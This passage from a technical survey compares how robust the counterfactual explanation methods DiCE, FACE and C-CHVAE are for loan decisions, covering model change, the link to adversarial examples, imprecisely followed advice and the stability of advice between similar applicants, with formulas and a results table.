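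*RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for testing counterfactuals under model change. The library includes none of the three methods, but its example run, on a data set with 34 features, includes a rough stand-in for FACE. This method returns the nearest suitable record, without FACE's graph or density weights. It scored 51.6% for robustness, while a method that finds the nearest counterfactual, and so resembles Wachter and colleagues' method, scored 0%. The records were about twice as far from the factual as the nearest counterfactuals. The test is strict, because a profile passes only if the network would still approve it after any small change to its weights. RNCE, which looks for a record that also passes this test, scored 100%, and its records were only 5% farther from the factual than the nearest suitable ones. FACE could probably use a similar check when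 it selects targets.

Ahmed and colleagues include DiCE, FACE and C-CHVAE in Recourse Bench but leave all three out of its test of future validity. In that test, each method generates advice for a model trained on German Credit, and the advice is then checked against a model trained on South German Credit, a different version of the data. All seven methods they tested were designed for robustness, yet with a neural network, the share of their advice that worked under both models ranged from 34% to 100%.

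None of these tests compares all three methods. Stępka and colleagues leave out C-CHVAE, and the multiplicity experiments don't include DiCE or FACE. Both include Growing Spheres, but the models and the kinds of change differ too much to use it as a common baseline for ranking C-CHVAE against DiCE.

### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares C-CHVAE with Natural Adversarial Examples (NAE), an attack that also searches the latent space of a generative model. It proves that the two methods have the same objective if no features are immutable and both use the same encoder and decoder. NAE minimises the distance between the original latent code and the new one, and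 C-CHVAE minimises the length of the shift between them, which is the same quantity.

The same objective does not guarantee the same answer, because both searches are random and several codes may be about equally close. The paper therefore also bounds the distance between the two resulting profiles:

$$\|x_C-x_N\|\le L\,(r_C+r_N)$$

Here r_C and r_N are the distances the two searches travelled in the latent space, and L is the most a decoded profile can move per unit of distance in that space. This bound can be very loose. In the loan example, L is about 2.2 and both distances are about 3.3, so the bound allows the profiles to be up to 15 apart, even though no two records in the file are more than 8.6 apart.

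In the experiments on COMPAS and Adult-Income, the average rank correlation between C-CHVAE's changes and NAE's was between 0.90 and 1.00, compared with 0.63 to 0.86 between C-CHVAE and two attacks that use the classifier's gradients. C-CHVAE and NAE therefore mostly changed the same features most, though rank correlation does not measure whether the changes were the same size. The paper also shows that, for a linear model and suitable settings, Wachter and colleagues' method gives the same result as either gradient attack, so C-CHVAE is not unusual in having such a link. The paper does not analyse DiCE or FACE.

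An input is adversarial if it changes the model's decision while the correct answer stays the same. These results do not show that C-CHVAE's advice exploits the model's errors in this way, because an applicant who moves to (7.33, 5) may have become more likely to repay. But C-CHVAE's objective does not distinguish that case from one where the model is wrong about the new profile. Training the decoder on real records makes the second case less likely but does not rule it out. If the model is wrong and the lender later corrects the error, the advice will stop working. A lender could reduce this risk by checking whether past borrowers similar to the suggested profile repaid, as well as whether the model approves it.

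### Advice followed inexactly

Under the original loan model, an applicant who aims for DiCE's or FACE's suggested income of 60,000 dollars can fall short by almost 10,000 dollars and still get the loan. With C-CHVAE's typical suggestion, the margin is only about 900 dollars. In this model, falling short of the target income by some amount has the same effect as raising the threshold by that amount, so the same margin protects against both.

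Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, point out that the features a person is supposed to keep the same can also change, and they define robustness separately for these and for the features to change. Suppose the loan applicant follows FACE's advice, reaches 60,000 dollars after seven years, and then changes employer, which puts them at (0, 6). The original model would still approve them, but the replacement model that counts years would give them a score of −0.8 and refuse.

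Recourse that tolerates more variation generally requires a larger change. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) treats this as an explicit trade-off, and its method, CROCO, guarantees a minimum level of robustness when the counterfactual changes slightly. There is little comparable evidence for DiCE, FACE and C-CHVAE. Stępka and colleagues' experiments, for example, cover only changes to the model.

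### Similar people, different advice

FACE often gives neighbouring applicants the same target, because both can follow the same chain of records, but a small difference can leave one of them without a path. With ε = 2.3, the loan applicant is 2.0 from the first record on the path, (3, 3). Someone with the same income and five months less in the job, (0.6, 3), is 2.4 away, so has no edge to that record. That person has a path only if the lender has kept the first applicant's record in the graph.

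DiCE and C-CHVAE can give the same person different advice on different runs. Depending on DiCE's random starting profiles, the loan applicant could receive (1, 6) and (3, 6) on one run and (1, 6) and (1, 8) on another, although the software's default starting points should avoid this. C-CHVAE draws random codes, so its answer varies unless the program fixes the random seed.

Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of stability for FACE and C-CHVAE, but not DiCE. They paired each person with the most similar person who had received the same decision, and compared the two counterfactuals:

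$$\text{instability}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d(c_i,\hat c_i)}{1+d(x_i,\hat x_i)}$$

Here x̂ᵢ is the similar person, ĉᵢ is that person's counterfactual, and d is a distance computed only on the continuous features. Lower scores are better.

| Data set | C-CHVAE | FACE | C-CHVAE, one immutable feature | FACE, one immutable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
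| Give Me Some Credit | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Adult-Income | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Law school | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

FACE was more stable in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues describe C-CHVAE as strongly robust, but it had the worst score on Adult-Income of the seven methods they tested when no features were immutable.

C-CHVAE's score is surprising because its counterfactuals for different people tend to cluster together. On Adult-Income, two randomly chosen people's counterfactuals were on average 0.38 apart for C-CHVAE and 1.48 apart for FACE, by the paper's diversity formula. Similar people's counterfactuals were therefore more than half as far apart as random people's for C-CHVAE, but only about 5% as far apart for FACE. Random sampling may account for much of C-CHVAE's variation. With one feature immutable, similar people's counterfactuals for C-CHVAE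 were only about 12% as far apart as random people's.

A method that sent everyone to the same record would score a perfect 0, so a low score does not show that the advice is good. The formula requires a counterfactual for both people in each pair, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they handled missing counterfactuals. If they dropped those pairs, FACE's scores leave out cases like the applicant at (0.6, 3), who gets no path although a nearly identical person gets one.
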